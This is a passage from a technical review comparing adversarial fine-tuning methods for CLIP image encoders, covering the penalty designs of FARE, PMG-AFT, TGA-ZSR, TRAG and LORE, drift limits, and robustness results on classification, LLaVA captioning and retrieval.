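FARE and PMG-AFT differ in three choices. FARE applies squared L2 distance to the image embedding and takes its target from the clean photograph, while PMG-AFT applies KL divergence to class probabilities and takes its target from the altered photograph. Comparing their scores therefore doesn't show which choice matters. A few ablations change fewer things at a time, but their results conflict on which distance works better.

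### What each distance leaves free

Squared L2 distance grows equally fast in every direction, including directions that don't distinguish any two texts. It also grows when only the vector's length changes.

The KL divergence depends only on how similar the image is to each listed text relative to the others, so it leaves the same parts of the embedding unconstrained as TeCoA's loss does. With TinyImageNet's 200 class texts, even a penalty of zero fixes at most 199 of the 512 directions in a ViT-B/32 embedding, and it never constrains the embedding's length.

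ImageNet's 1,000 class texts can cover every direction, but they do so very unevenly. Cui and colleagues calculated how uneven by expanding the KL divergence for small drifts. Write Δ for the change in the image embedding after scaling to length one, $\hat t_k$ for the text embeddings scaled in the same way, and $p_k$ for CLIP's probabilities. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_{i<j}p_i\,p_j\big((\hat t_i-\hat t_j)\cdot\Delta\big)^2 .$$

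Both orders of the KL divergence give this expression, so the order matters only once the predictions have moved well apart.

The penalty on drift along the line between two texts is weighted by the product of their probabilities. For the photograph that CLIP calls 95% dog, 5% cat and 0.01% truck, the dog–cat weight is about 0.048, and the dog–truck weight is about 500 times smaller. Most of the 1,000 classes have similarly low probabilities, so their texts hardly constrain this photograph's embedding. AGFT's softened target spreads the weight more widely, which may be one reason why softening helped. With its main setting, the dog–cat weight roughly doubles and the dog–truck weight grows roughly tenfold.

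Cui's group summarised the unevenness as a coverage score, which equals $k/512$ if $k$ of the 512 directions share the weight equally and the rest get none. Squared L2 distance weights all 512 directions equally, so it scores 1. The KL penalty with all 1,000 ImageNet texts averaged 0.026, or about 13 directions, on images from 13 datasets. The expansion holds only for small drifts, so the group repeated the calculation over the full drift of a trained model and got 0.031, or about 16 directions.

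Broad coverage also has a drawback. Squared L2 distance penalizes a drift that changes no prediction as much as an equally long drift that changes the prediction from dog to cat. An encoder has to move to become robust, and this penalty doesn't steer the movement towards harmless directions.

### L2 against KL in experiments

Wang and colleagues compared distances and layers directly in the PMG-AFT paper. They trained on TinyImageNet at 1/255, replacing the KL divergence with other distances at either the output or the layer before it. The version without a penalty is TeCoA.

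| Penalty towards the reference encoder | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (TeCoA) | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| KL on the output | 55.71% | 31.95% |
| L2 on the output | 48.21% | 27.23% |
| L2 on the penultimate feature | 38.32% | 22.90% |
| Cosine distance on the penultimate feature | 52.98% | 24.53% |

A KL penalty on the output gives the best results on both measures, and an L2 penalty on the feature does worse than no penalty. The table alone doesn't establish that FARE chose the wrong distance and layer, because FARE's set-up differs from this one in several ways.

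The weights are the most likely problem. The main text has only one setting, α = β = 1, and no sign of separate tuning for each distance, although the distances have very different scales. In the earlier example, the reference predicts (0.95, 0.0499, 0.0001) and an attack moves the fine-tuned prediction to (0.45, 0.05, 0.5). The KL divergence is 3.92, while the squared L2 distance is 0.50 and can never exceed 2. If the output in the table means class probabilities, a weight of 1 made the L2 penalty several times weaker than the KL penalty on such images. A very weak penalty would explain an accuracy barely above TeCoA's.

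The L2 penalty on the feature was probably too large in scale. For vectors scaled to length one, squared L2 distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so the two penalties should give similar results. Their clean accuracies differ by nearly 15 points, which suggests that the L2 version used unscaled vectors. Squared distances between unscaled embeddings can be very large, and on ViT-L/14 Schlarmann and colleagues measured averages from tens to several hundreds. A penalty that worked would also have kept the model near CLIP's clean accuracy of 59.98%, so the drop to 38.32% looks more like a failure to minimise the penalty than a consequence of staying close to CLIP.

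Wang's group also added each distance to a label loss, whereas FARE uses no label loss. Cross-entropy pulls the image embedding towards the text embedding of its class, while an L2 penalty resists movement in every direction. In addition, the reference encoder received altered images, so a small distance has a different meaning.

The October 2026 paper by Cui and colleagues makes a second comparison using clean images as the reference. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at 2/255, adding to TeCoA's label loss either the squared L2 distance between unit-length embeddings or a KL penalty with the reference prediction first. They also measured how far each encoder had moved from CLIP on 500 images from each of 15 datasets not used in training. The last two columns give the KL divergence from CLIP's clean predictions over the classes of those datasets. Two of the 15 use ImageNet classes, which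 the KL penalty covered, and the other 13 have their own class lists.

| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean drift (length-one embeddings) | KL from CLIP, clean images | KL from CLIP, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | 58.69% | 34.44% | 0.179 | 0.508 | 1.127 |
| KL | 54.81% | 34.91% | 0.326 | 0.632 | 1.073 |
| Both | 58.72% | 34.44% | 0.178 | 0.486 | 1.091 |

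Here L2 keeps almost four points more clean accuracy than KL, and robust accuracy is about equal. On clean images from new datasets, the L2 encoder's predictions also stay closer to CLIP's, even when measured by KL divergence. This suggests that a penalty computed over a fixed list of texts preserves predictions for other texts less well. Under attack, the KL encoder's predictions are slightly closer to CLIP's.

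The comparison isn't quite even. Cui's group chose the KL weight from five values by accuracy on the same 16 datasets reported in the table, and clean accuracy was still rising at the largest value, 7. They set the L2 weight to 15, the value used for their own method, without tuning it separately. More tuning could narrow the gap. The result does at least rule out a general conflict between L2 and a label loss, so the poor L2 scores in Wang's ablation probably come from the weights, the altered reference images, or both.

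Schlarmann and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 with FARE at 4/255 using either squared L2 or the ℓ1 distance, the sum of absolute differences. Average clean accuracy on the zero-shot datasets was 48.6% with either distance. Robust accuracy at 2/255 was 33.9% with ℓ1 and 33.7% with squared L2, and at 4/255 it was 21.9% with both. Both distances constrain every entry of the embedding, so the similar results suggest that which entries a distance constrains matters more than its exact formula.

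### Clean or altered reference image

Every penalty discussed so far feeds the altered image $z$ to the encoder in training. The reference encoder can receive either the clean image $x$, as in FARE and AGFT, or the same altered image, as in PMG-AFT. The difference between the two targets follows from a simple identity:

$$f_\theta(z)-f_0(x)=\big(f_\theta(z)-f_0(z)\big)+\big(f_0(z)-f_0(x)\big).$$

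A penalty with a clean reference compares the fine-tuned encoder's embedding of an attacked image with CLIP's embedding of the clean image. It covers both the difference between the two encoders on the attacked image and the change the attack causes in CLIP's embedding, so it falls only if the encoder stays close to CLIP and also resists the attack. If the reference is instead CLIP's embedding of the attacked image, the penalty covers only the difference between the encoders, so the original CLIP has a penalty of zero even though it has no robustness.

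An invented example in two dimensions shows how the choice of reference image affects training. CLIP embeds a dog photograph at (1, 0), and an attack moves CLIP's embedding to (0, 1), next to "cat". The partly robust encoder in training embeds the same altered photograph at (0.8, 0.2). If the reference is the clean photograph, the squared distance is 0.08 and the penalty pushes the embedding towards "dog". If the reference is the altered photograph, the squared distance is 1.28 and the penalty pushes the embedding towards "cat", so the label loss has to outweigh the penalty.

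How often the reference is wrong depends on how often attacks on the fine-tuned encoder also fool CLIP. At first the two encoders are identical, so an attack fools both. As they diverge, some altered images may no longer fool CLIP. CLIP's predictions on those images are close to its predictions on the clean ones, so using either as the reference has nearly the same effect.

Wang's results fit this account. Adding only the reference term to TeCoA raised clean accuracy but made the encoder somewhat easier to attack, and PMG-AFT compensates with its self-consistency term. In the distance ablation, cosine distance on the feature also raised clean accuracy above TeCoA's but lowered robust accuracy.

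With an altered reference, the penalty measures only how far the encoder has moved from CLIP, since both encoders receive the same input. This suits a method that gets robustness from another loss and needs the penalty just to preserve CLIP's abilities. CAW uses a clean reference for its KL term and an altered one for its L2 term. None of these experiments changes only the reference image, so its effect has to be inferred from the formulas and from ablations that also changed other things.

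### Penalising the attention map

A penalty can also act on a quantity computed inside the encoder. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024) proposed TGA-ZSR, which compares maps of how well each part of an image matches a class text. The encoder cuts the image into patches and produces a vector for each. The dot product of each patch vector with the text embedding of the correct class gives one number per patch, or 49 numbers for ViT-B/32. TGA-ZSR arranges these numbers in a 7-by-7 grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and normalises it to form the text-guided attention map.

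Yu and colleagues found that attacks shift this map. In several clean photographs of animals, the highest values lay on the head. After an attack that changed the predicted class, they moved to the background or another object, or disappeared. TGA-ZSR therefore trains the encoder to keep the map in place. With $A_\theta$ for the map of the encoder in training and $A_0$ for CLIP's, the loss for one image is

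$$L_{\text{CE}}(z,y)+\alpha\,\|A_\theta(z)-A_0(x)\|_2+\beta\,\|A_\theta(x)-A_0(x)\|_2,$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy with labels, α is 0.08 and β is 0.05. Both penalties take the clean image as the reference. FARE needs only one penalty because its attack searches for the image with the largest distance, so the clean image can't be further away. The attack in TGA-ZSR maximises the cross-entropy instead. The clean map could then drift further than the attacked one, which is a reason to penalise it separately.

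Yu's group trained ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet at 1/255 and compared averages over 16 datasets:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust, 100 PGD steps | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 64.42% | 4.90% | 0.09% |
| TeCoA | 45.81% | 28.06% | 26.55% |
| FARE | 59.85% | 18.25% | 19.78% |
| PMG-AFT | 46.60% | 32.51% | 30.78% |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.44% | 42.09% | 30.86% |

TGA-ZSR leads PMG-AFT by almost ten points against PGD but by only 0.08 points against AutoAttack. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because Yu's group reduced β to 0.009 for the AutoAttack experiment. FARE's accuracy is also higher under AutoAttack than under the weaker PGD attack, which would be odd if both results came from the same model. Still, PMG-AFT lost less than two points from PGD to AutoAttack while TGA-ZSR lost eleven, so much of TGA-ZSR's robustness to PGD probably came from gradients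 that mislead PGD. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is limited.

Their ablation also points to the penalty on clean images. Cross-entropy alone reached 44.97% clean accuracy and 29.45% robust accuracy under PGD. Adding the penalty on attacked images raised these to 49.96% and 31.71%, and then adding the penalty on clean images raised them to 56.48% and 41.96%. The clean-image penalty thus accounted for about ten of the 12.5 points of robust accuracy gained. The group cut this penalty's weight by more than four fifths before running AutoAttack.

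Replacing TGA-ZSR's text-guided map with one from Grad-CAM, a standard gradient-based method, gave 45.02% clean and 29.47% robust accuracy, about the same as cross-entropy alone, so the text guidance is essential to the result. TGA-ZSR has a 2026 successor, Comp-TGA.

The attention penalty keeps the attention map close to CLIP's but constrains the final embedding only loosely, because the map uses a single text per image and normalising it removes the overall level of similarity. When Cui's group retrained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet at 2/255, its clean drift was 0.663, the largest of the ten encoders they measured and above TeCoA's 0.444. The retrained model reached 52.57% clean accuracy and 29.32% robust accuracy under APGD, below PMG-AFT on both.

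### Weighting directions by how texts respond

Cui and colleagues propose textual response-aware guidance (TRAG) to address the weaknesses they found in both distances. Feature matching, their name for penalties on embeddings, covers all directions but doesn't give more weight to those that matter for meaning. Prediction matching gives those directions more weight but depends on the listed texts and CLIP's probabilities for them. TRAG keeps a squared distance between embeddings and gives each direction its own weight.

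The weights come from the text encoder. For a known text such as "dog", Cui's group calculated how the text embedding moves when the numbers that represent the word at the encoder's input change slightly. Some directions of the embedding respond strongly and others barely at all. They treat the strong directions as the ones along which related meanings differ, and penalise image drift along those directions more heavily. With $J_j$ for the matrix of responses of text $j$ and $n_j$ for its number of tokens (words or word pieces), the weights for that text are

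$$W_j=\sqrt{J_jJ_j^{\top}/n_j}.$$

The square root comes from a proof about how to divide a fixed total weight among directions. The aim is to minimise the average worst-case change in similarity that a drift can cause without exceeding a given penalty. Suppose the responses have a mean square of 9 in one direction and 1 in another, and the weights $q_1$ and $q_2$ sum to 2. The quantity to minimise is then $9/q_1+1/q_2$. Equal weights give 10, as do weights proportional to the mean squares (1.8 and 0.2). Weights proportional to the square roots of the mean squares (1.5 and 0.5) give 8, the minimum.

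For each image $x$, TRAG averages the matrices $W_j$ of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, using CLIP's probabilities for the clean image, and rescales the result $M_x$ so that the total weight is 512, as it would be for plain squared L2 distance. With Δ for the difference between the embedding of the altered image and CLIP's embedding of the clean one, both scaled to length one, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}+\lambda\,\Delta^{\top}M_x\,\Delta,\qquad \lambda=15.$$

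PGD maximises the whole loss. Computing the text responses takes about six minutes and happens only once. Training takes 4.11 hours on two graphics cards, compared with 4.08 hours for TeCoA.

The response to a tiny change in the input numbers is only a proxy for real differences in meaning, because most such changes don't correspond to any word. Cui's group checked this proxy by comparing each penalty's weights with the directions in which the class texts of 13 test datasets vary. The similarity averaged 0.281 for TRAG and 0.149 for the KL penalty.

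#### Classification and LLaVA

The next table gives results after fine-tuning on ImageNet at 2/255. The classification columns show averages over 16 datasets for ViT-B/32 under two 20-iteration APGD attacks. The LLaVA columns show captioning scores on 500 COCO images after swapping in a ViT-L/14 encoder without retraining anything else. QT-AFT, a 2025 method, adds training on detailed image captions to FARE's squared distance.

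| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | LLaVA captions, clean | LLaVA captions, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 49.20% | 26.33% | 101.9 | 40.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.08% | 31.99% | 93.1 | 35.8 |
| AGFT | 56.35% | 33.60% | 102.9 | 38.4 |
| TGA-ZSR | 52.57% | 29.32% | 100.1 | 42.1 |
| FARE | 57.09% | 29.34% | 115.7 | 70.1 |
| QT-AFT | 56.07% | 29.86% | 117.9 | 71.3 |
| TRAG | 59.60% | 35.09% | 116.2 | 73.5 |

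TRAG has the highest clean and robust accuracy in classification, and it also led on both at the three other perturbation sizes tested, from 1/255 to 4/255. Its averages varied by only a few hundredths of a point over five training runs. Part of the lead comes from ImageNet, where the label loss raises clean accuracy to 71.16%. Without ImageNet, TRAG's lead over FARE in clean accuracy shrinks from 2.5 to 1.7 points, and its lead over AGFT in robust accuracy shrinks from 1.5 to 1.0. FARE has higher clean accuracy than TRAG on aircraft, flowers, dishes and car models. All the methods score below 23% on EuroSAT's satellite images, compared with 43.72% for CLIP.

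TRAG keeps most of its advantage without weighting the directions. In the ablation above, the plain squared L2 penalty used the same label loss and training recipe and reached 58.69% clean and 34.44% robust accuracy, ahead of every published competitor on both. The weighting adds 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 0.65 of robust accuracy. Using the same average weights for every image, or assigning the response matrices to the wrong texts, removes most of that gain.

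The gap between methods is larger in the LLaVA columns than in classification. Methods that compare embeddings score 115 to 118 on clean images and at least 70 under attack. The others score 93 to 103 on clean images and 36 to 42 under attack. AGFT, which its inventors had not yet tested inside an assistant, does no better than TeCoA with LLaVA, and PMG-AFT does worse, although both are much more robust than TeCoA as classifiers. This is the strongest evidence for a penalty on embeddings when the encoder is meant to replace CLIP in an existing system.

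TRAG's result also weakens one argument for FARE. TRAG's penalty compares embeddings scaled to length one, so it does not constrain their original length, yet LLaVA performs as well with TRAG as with FARE. For LLaVA, preserving the embedding's direction seems to matter more than penalising changes in its length.

A smaller drift isn't always better. TRAG has a larger clean drift than FARE (0.242 against 0.161), but its predictions under attack are closer to CLIP's clean predictions (KL divergence of 0.995 against 1.187). On clean images, FARE's predictions are slightly closer (0.433 against 0.453).

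#### Image–text retrieval

Retrieval tests the shared space more directly than classification, because the texts are full sentences. The model must find one of a photograph's captions among all captions in the dataset, or find the photograph that a caption describes. Cui's group fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on CC3M, about three million captioned web images, using the captions in place of class labels for TRAG and TeCoA. For PMG-AFT and AGFT, the captions in each batch were the list of texts. The table shows how often the top result was correct on Flickr30k, which has 1,000 test photographs with five captions each. The attack altered the photographs by up to 2/255 to lower their similarity to their own captions.

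| Method | Find caption, clean | Find image, clean | Find caption, attacked | Find image, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 82.60% | 62.08% | 0.30% | 0.16% |
| TeCoA | 69.20% | 55.96% | 45.00% | 34.44% |
| PMG-AFT | 76.00% | 59.44% | 54.70% | 42.20% |
| AGFT | 77.20% | 60.70% | 56.80% | 43.02% |
| FARE | 78.70% | 61.62% | 52.50% | 39.34% |
| QT-AFT | 80.60% | 64.48% | 55.10% | 44.80% |
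| TRAG | 81.10% | 65.78% | 58.70% | 46.72% |

FARE keeps more clean accuracy than the two KL methods but loses more under attack, as it does in classification. TRAG leads the other fine-tuned encoders in all four columns. On clean photographs it is slightly worse than the original CLIP at finding captions but better at finding images, presumably because training on captions gives it practice at this task. TRAG also leads on COCO, where it finds the right caption for 30.96% of attacked photographs, compared with 25.66% for FARE, and with two other image–text models, CoCa and SigLIP. Accuracy falls much further for all methods if the attacker also replaces one word of each caption, choosing the word and the image changes separately. The average of top-1 and top-10 caption retrieval on Flickr30k is then 35.40% for TRAG, 34.95% for AGFT and 33.50% for FARE.

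Cui and colleagues ablated the penalty only on classification, so we don't know how much of the retrieval lead comes from the weighted directions and how much from combining a caption loss with any penalty on embeddings. QT-AFT ranks second in most columns, which suggests that the combination accounts for a good part of the lead.

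## Unstable early training and explicit limits on drift

FARE's loss is also an upper bound on clean drift, but a loose one at the start of training, when the loss is still large. For ViT-L/14 at 4/255, the average loss under attack falls from about 900 before training to about 80 after it. During training, clean drift can rise from zero into the hundreds without exceeding the loss.

In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP with FARE's loss on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. Clean accuracy dropped sharply in the first steps, and the drop grew with the budget. Their conference slides add that a significant loss of clean accuracy remained even after training converged. They saw similar early drops in other image encoders, including CLIP's ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained only on images.

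Their explanation is that an encoder without robustness passes through poor states on its way to becoming robust, and may settle in a local minimum after losing much of its pretrained knowledge. An encoder can also lower FARE's loss by giving all images similar embeddings. As an invented example, suppose the reference embeddings of a batch lie at an average squared distance of 100 from their common mean, while the attack moves each embedding by a squared distance of 900. An encoder that gave every image the mean embedding would cut the loss to a ninth of its starting value but could not classify anything. Even the first steps in that direction could hurt. Nobody has tested whether this happens to CLIP, but it would explain the larger drop at larger budgets.

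### A strong budget at the start

The problem also occurs outside FARE. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) encountered it in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, using class labels and no proximity penalty. They added a new classification layer to each of six ordinary pretrained models, two of them CLIP image encoders, and fine-tuned them with adversarial training on five small datasets. The models were trained on the classes they were tested on, so this was not zero-shot classification, but like FARE's encoder, they started with no robustness.

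Without attacks, validation accuracy rose from the first of 50 epochs. With an attack budget of 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, epoch 25 on car models, and past epoch 30 on aircraft. Longer delays correlated with worse final accuracy, at above 90%. Models that had been adversarially pretrained did much better.

The remedy was to raise the budget gradually. Ngnawé and colleagues trained without any attack for 12 epochs, increased ε in a straight line until epoch 37, and held it at the target for the rest. These are the results for CLIP's vision transformer at 4/255:

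| Dataset | Clean, fixed budget | Clean, rising budget | Robust, fixed budget | Robust, rising budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5.0% | 69.8% | 3.3% | 33.9% |
| Caltech256 | 31.9% | 74.8% | 15.5% | 46.6% |
| Car models | 4.9% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 58.6% |
| Bird species | 14.0% | 74.4% | 3.6% | 35.7% |
| Dog breeds | 7.9% | 63.2% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

They also tried raising the attack budget from zero to its full value in one step. Validation accuracy fell back to its starting value and recovered only if the increase came early. Having just learned the task well did not protect the model, so the sudden increase seems to cause the drop, regardless of when it happens.

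Khodabandeh and colleagues compared their remedy with FARE at a constant budget, not a rising one. Raising the budget on a schedule would add almost no computation to training, but it has not been tested as an alternative to an explicit limit on drift.

### A fixed weight on clean drift

The obvious repair is to add a second penalty for clean images alone. With a fixed weight λ, the loss for one image becomes

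$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f_\theta(z)-f_0(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The trouble is in the gradient of the added term. Write $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of the clean embedding with respect to the weights. The gradient is then

$$2\lambda\,J^{\top}\big(f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\big).$$

At the starting weights, the fine-tuned and pretrained encoders produce the same embeddings, so the penalty and its gradient are zero for every weight λ. The penalty pulls an embedding back only after it has drifted. Suppose that, in a single dimension, the attacked images push the clean embedding outwards with a constant strength of 6, and the penalty pulls it back with a strength of 2λ times the drift. The two balance at a drift of 6 when λ = 0.5 and at a drift of 3 when λ = 1. A λ large enough to limit drift early in training also restricts the encoder later, when it must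 change to become robust.

Khodabandeh and colleagues tried fixed weights λ of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, training at 2/255 on ImageNet-100, and plotted clean against robust accuracy. Raising λ recovered clean accuracy but sharply reduced robustness. Throughout the curve, their own method, LORE, kept more robust accuracy than any of these weights at the same clean accuracy.

### Limits and weights are different problems

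Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a general reason why no fixed penalty weight may be good enough. For example, minimising cos *x* for angles from 0° to 90° while keeping sin *x* at or below 0.5 gives 30°, where the cosine is 0.87. If the limit is replaced by a weighted penalty, the quantity to minimise becomes cos *x* + *c* sin *x*. Its minimum is at 90° for any *c* below 1, which breaks the limit because the sine is 1. For any *c* above 1, the minimum is at 0°, where the cosine is largest, so no value of *c* gives 30°.

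When a trade-off curve is not convex, minimizing a weighted sum of the objectives can reach only the points on its convex envelope, the curve formed by a string stretched underneath it. Trade-offs in neural-network training are not guaranteed to be convex. Even when they are, the weight sets the rate at which one objective is traded for another, not the level either one reaches, so finding a suitable weight takes trial and error. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, reducing a network to half its connections took seven full training runs.

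Their argument applies less well to clean drift. They aim it at strict requirements, such as a memory limit on a phone, and accept that a penalty may suit a softer preference. Nobody needs an encoder to drift by exactly 10%, because drift is only a stand-in for accuracy. They also solved the cosine example only by adjusting the multiplier in a controlled way that damps its oscillations. LORE uses plain gradient steps, so that result doesn't cover it.

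### How LORE works

LORE, short for Lagrangian-optimised robust embeddings, minimises FARE's loss under a limit on the clean drift of each image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f_\theta(z)-f_0(x)\|_2^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\|_2^2\le\rho\,\|f_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

ρ is the encoder's maximum allowed squared drift, as a fraction of the reference embedding's squared length. For the reference embedding (3, 4), the squared length is 25, so ρ = 0.1 allows a squared drift of 2.5. A fine-tuned embedding of (3.3, 3.6) has a squared drift of 0.25, well within the limit. One at (1.5, 5) has a squared drift of 3.25, which exceeds the limit by 0.75.

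Gradient descent cannot handle such a limit directly. LORE therefore attaches a multiplier to each image and solves

$$\max_\omega\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f_\theta(z)-f_0(x)\|_2^2+\lambda_\omega(x)\big(\|f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\|_2^2-\rho\|f_0(x)\|_2^2\big)\Big].$$

The multiplier $\lambda_\omega(x)$ comes from a small network with weights ω. It has two layers, with 512 units in the hidden one, and takes the reference embedding as its input, which training has to compute anyway. Its last step is the Softplus function, log(1 + eˢ), which keeps every multiplier positive. For each batch of images, training proceeds as follows:

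1. Ten PGD steps find an altered copy of each image whose embedding lies far from the reference embedding of the clean one.
2. The optimiser updates the encoder to lower the sum in the square brackets, using the altered copies from step 1.
3. Step 2 repeats until the encoder has had K updates on the same altered copies. The usual setting is K = 5.
4. The optimiser updates the small network once, in the direction that raises the multipliers of images over the limit and lowers those of images under it.

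An image's embedding is pulled back more strongly if it has drifted past the limit, while images within the limit leave the encoder freer to adapt for robustness.

LORE's clean term, like the fixed penalty, has a zero gradient at the starting weights, so the first update is the same as FARE's. The drift limit is also satisfied there, so the multipliers are first pushed down. LORE can start correcting drift only at the second update on the first batch, once the weights have moved. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that the multipliers were higher on average in the early steps, and that at 10/255 clean accuracy held steady with LORE but collapsed with FARE.

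Early in training, LORE's clean embeddings drifted further from their references at larger perturbation budgets (1/255, 2/255 and 4/255). The drift then shrank and settled mostly under the threshold, whereas FARE had no mechanism to reduce its drift. Ramirez and colleagues warn that in constrained training generally, a limit that holds on training data may fail on new data. The LORE encoder trained at 4/255 classified 17.7% of EuroSAT's satellite images correctly, against 46.1% for CLIP and 15.7% for FARE, so whatever limit held on ImageNet photographs gave very little protection there.

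#### One multiplier or one per image

A single multiplier shared by all images is simpler, but it can enforce the limit only on average. If one image drifts by 0% and another by 20%, the average of 10% satisfies ρ = 0.1, although the second image drifts by twice the limit. When Khodabandeh and colleagues compared a shared multiplier with the network, clean accuracy was about the same, but the network gave clearly higher robust accuracy throughout training.

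Their theory does not predict this result. Every encoder that meets the limit on each image also meets it on average, so the shared multiplier allows more encoders and should allow at least as much robustness. The network's advantage must come from how it affects training. For instance, it can increase the penalty on images whose embeddings drift without increasing it on the rest. The network adds little training time. Fifty iterations took 551 seconds with the network, 533 with the shared multiplier, and 692 with a second CLIP model computing the multipliers.

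### What the theory guarantees

The limit on drift limits how much any cosine similarity can change. The same steps as in the proof for FARE give a bound of 2√ρ, which is 0.63 for ρ = 0.1, but geometry gives a tighter one. A vector that moves by at most √ρ of its length turns by at most arcsin √ρ, or 18.4° here. After scaling to length one, the old and new embeddings are at most 2 sin 9.2° = 0.32 apart, so no similarity can change by more than this distance.

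Even a change of 0.32 is far too large for CLIP. In the measurements by Cui's group, CLIP's highest class similarity on clean images exceeded the average over all classes by only 0.075. The gap between an image's similarities to two class texts cannot change quite as much as a single similarity, because the texts resemble each other. If two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the difference between their unit vectors has length 0.63, so the gap can change by at most 0.63 × 0.32 = 0.20, which is still enough to reverse a prediction. To protect the dog–cat gap of 0.03 from the earlier example, the limit on single similarities would need a ρ of about 0.0002, some 400 times smaller than the value in use.

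The encoders stay much closer to the reference than the guarantee requires. Khodabandeh and colleagues trained at 2/255 with ρ from about 0.01 to 1, and the cosine similarity between the fine-tuned and reference embeddings of clean images lay between about 0.955 and 0.99. As ρ grew, robust accuracy rose from below 10% to about 25%, while clean accuracy stayed between roughly 70% and 72%. A tight limit was therefore a poor choice in this experiment, since it gave up most of the robustness to keep two points of clean accuracy.

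At ρ = 1, the loose end of the range, the limit permits an embedding at almost a right angle to its reference, but the measured similarity was at least about 0.955. So the limit had little effect there, at least for typical images, and FARE's own loss kept the encoder close.

#### The cost of a limit

Khodabandeh and colleagues also prove a bound on how much robustness the limit can cost. Write $R$ for the lowest average FARE loss that any encoder of the given design can reach, $R_\rho$ for the lowest that an encoder within the limit can reach, and $f^*$ and $f^*_\rho$ for the two encoders that reach them. Then

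$$0\;\le\;R_\rho-R\;\le\;\sqrt{k}\,\big(L_\rho+L'\big)\,\varepsilon+\|f^*_\rho-f^*\| .$$

Here $k$ is the number of pixel values, and $L_\rho$ and $L'$ measure how fast the two encoders' outputs can change with their inputs. For a 224-by-224 image and ε = 4/255, the factor √k·ε is about 6, and the rates that multiply it may be large in a deep network. The proof also assumes a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which squared L2 distance does not. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. According to the paper, this affects only the constants.

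The experiments by Khodabandeh and colleagues report accuracies and drift, but not $R$, $R_\rho$ or the two rates, so they can hardly confirm, as the group claim, that the bound is tight in practice. The zero on the left of the statement is more informative. The limit removes encoders from the search, so the best remaining one can be no more robust than the best overall. Yet LORE was more robust than FARE in most tests, which is possible only if FARE's training stops well short of the best encoder it could reach. The group say as much when they credit the limit with steering training away from poor local minima.

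A companion proof bounds the gap between the original constrained problem and the version with multipliers. The bound has the same large term √k·ε, and one step of the proof is wrong as written. The proof sets all optimal multipliers to zero because the encoder stays inside the original limit. But the multipliers belong to a slightly tighter limit, and an image exactly on that limit can have a positive multiplier. Restoring the missing term repairs the argument but gives a somewhat weaker bound.

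#### Does a smaller class of encoders generalise better?

A further argument concerns generalisation, meaning how well the loss on training images predicts the loss on new ones. For $n$ training images and embeddings no longer than $M$, a standard result bounds the gap between the two by

$$2\,\mathfrak{R}_n+M\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The first term, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the encoders under consideration could fit random noise. The search for the worst perturbation makes the adversarial loss complicated and this term large. A limit on drift leaves fewer encoders, and a smaller set can fit noise no better than the larger set that contains it, so the bound can only go down.

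For ImageNet's 1.28 million images, with δ = 0.05 and an illustrative length of $M$ = 10, the second term is only about 0.02. The bound therefore depends mainly on the complexity term, which Khodabandeh and colleagues do not estimate. They call such bounds "notoriously crude" because they often vastly overstate the real gap and fail to capture well-known behaviour of large networks.

The argument also applies only to new images of the same kind as the training images. After fine-tuning, CLIP's performance drops most on other kinds of images, such as satellite photographs, which the bound does not cover. A direct test would compare training and held-out loss for encoders with different ρ, but the published curves show accuracy. The argument explains why a limit might help generalisation but does not show that it has.

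### Zero-shot accuracy

The main comparison uses ViT-B/32, fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on the 13 other datasets that Schlarmann's group used, with the same two 100-step APGD attacks. The original CLIP averages 64.0% accuracy on clean images.

| Training budget | Clean, FARE | Clean, LORE | 2/255, FARE | 2/255, LORE | 4/255, FARE | 4/255, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 17.0% | 20.8% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
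| 2/255 | 54.1% | 57.0% | 26.7% | 29.6% | 9.4% | 10.8% |
| 4/255 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 30.1% | 35.0% | 18.2% | 22.5% |
| 6/255 | 36.0% | 42.5% | 26.5% | 32.1% | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 41.2% | 23.8% | 31.9% | 18.0% | 24.2% |
| 10/255 | 28.0% | 41.2% | 22.2% | 30.3% | 17.1% | 22.5% |

LORE leads in every cell, and its lead in clean accuracy grows from half a point at 1/255 to 13.2 points at 10/255. This fits the early-instability explanation, since FARE's early collapse also worsens as the budget grows.

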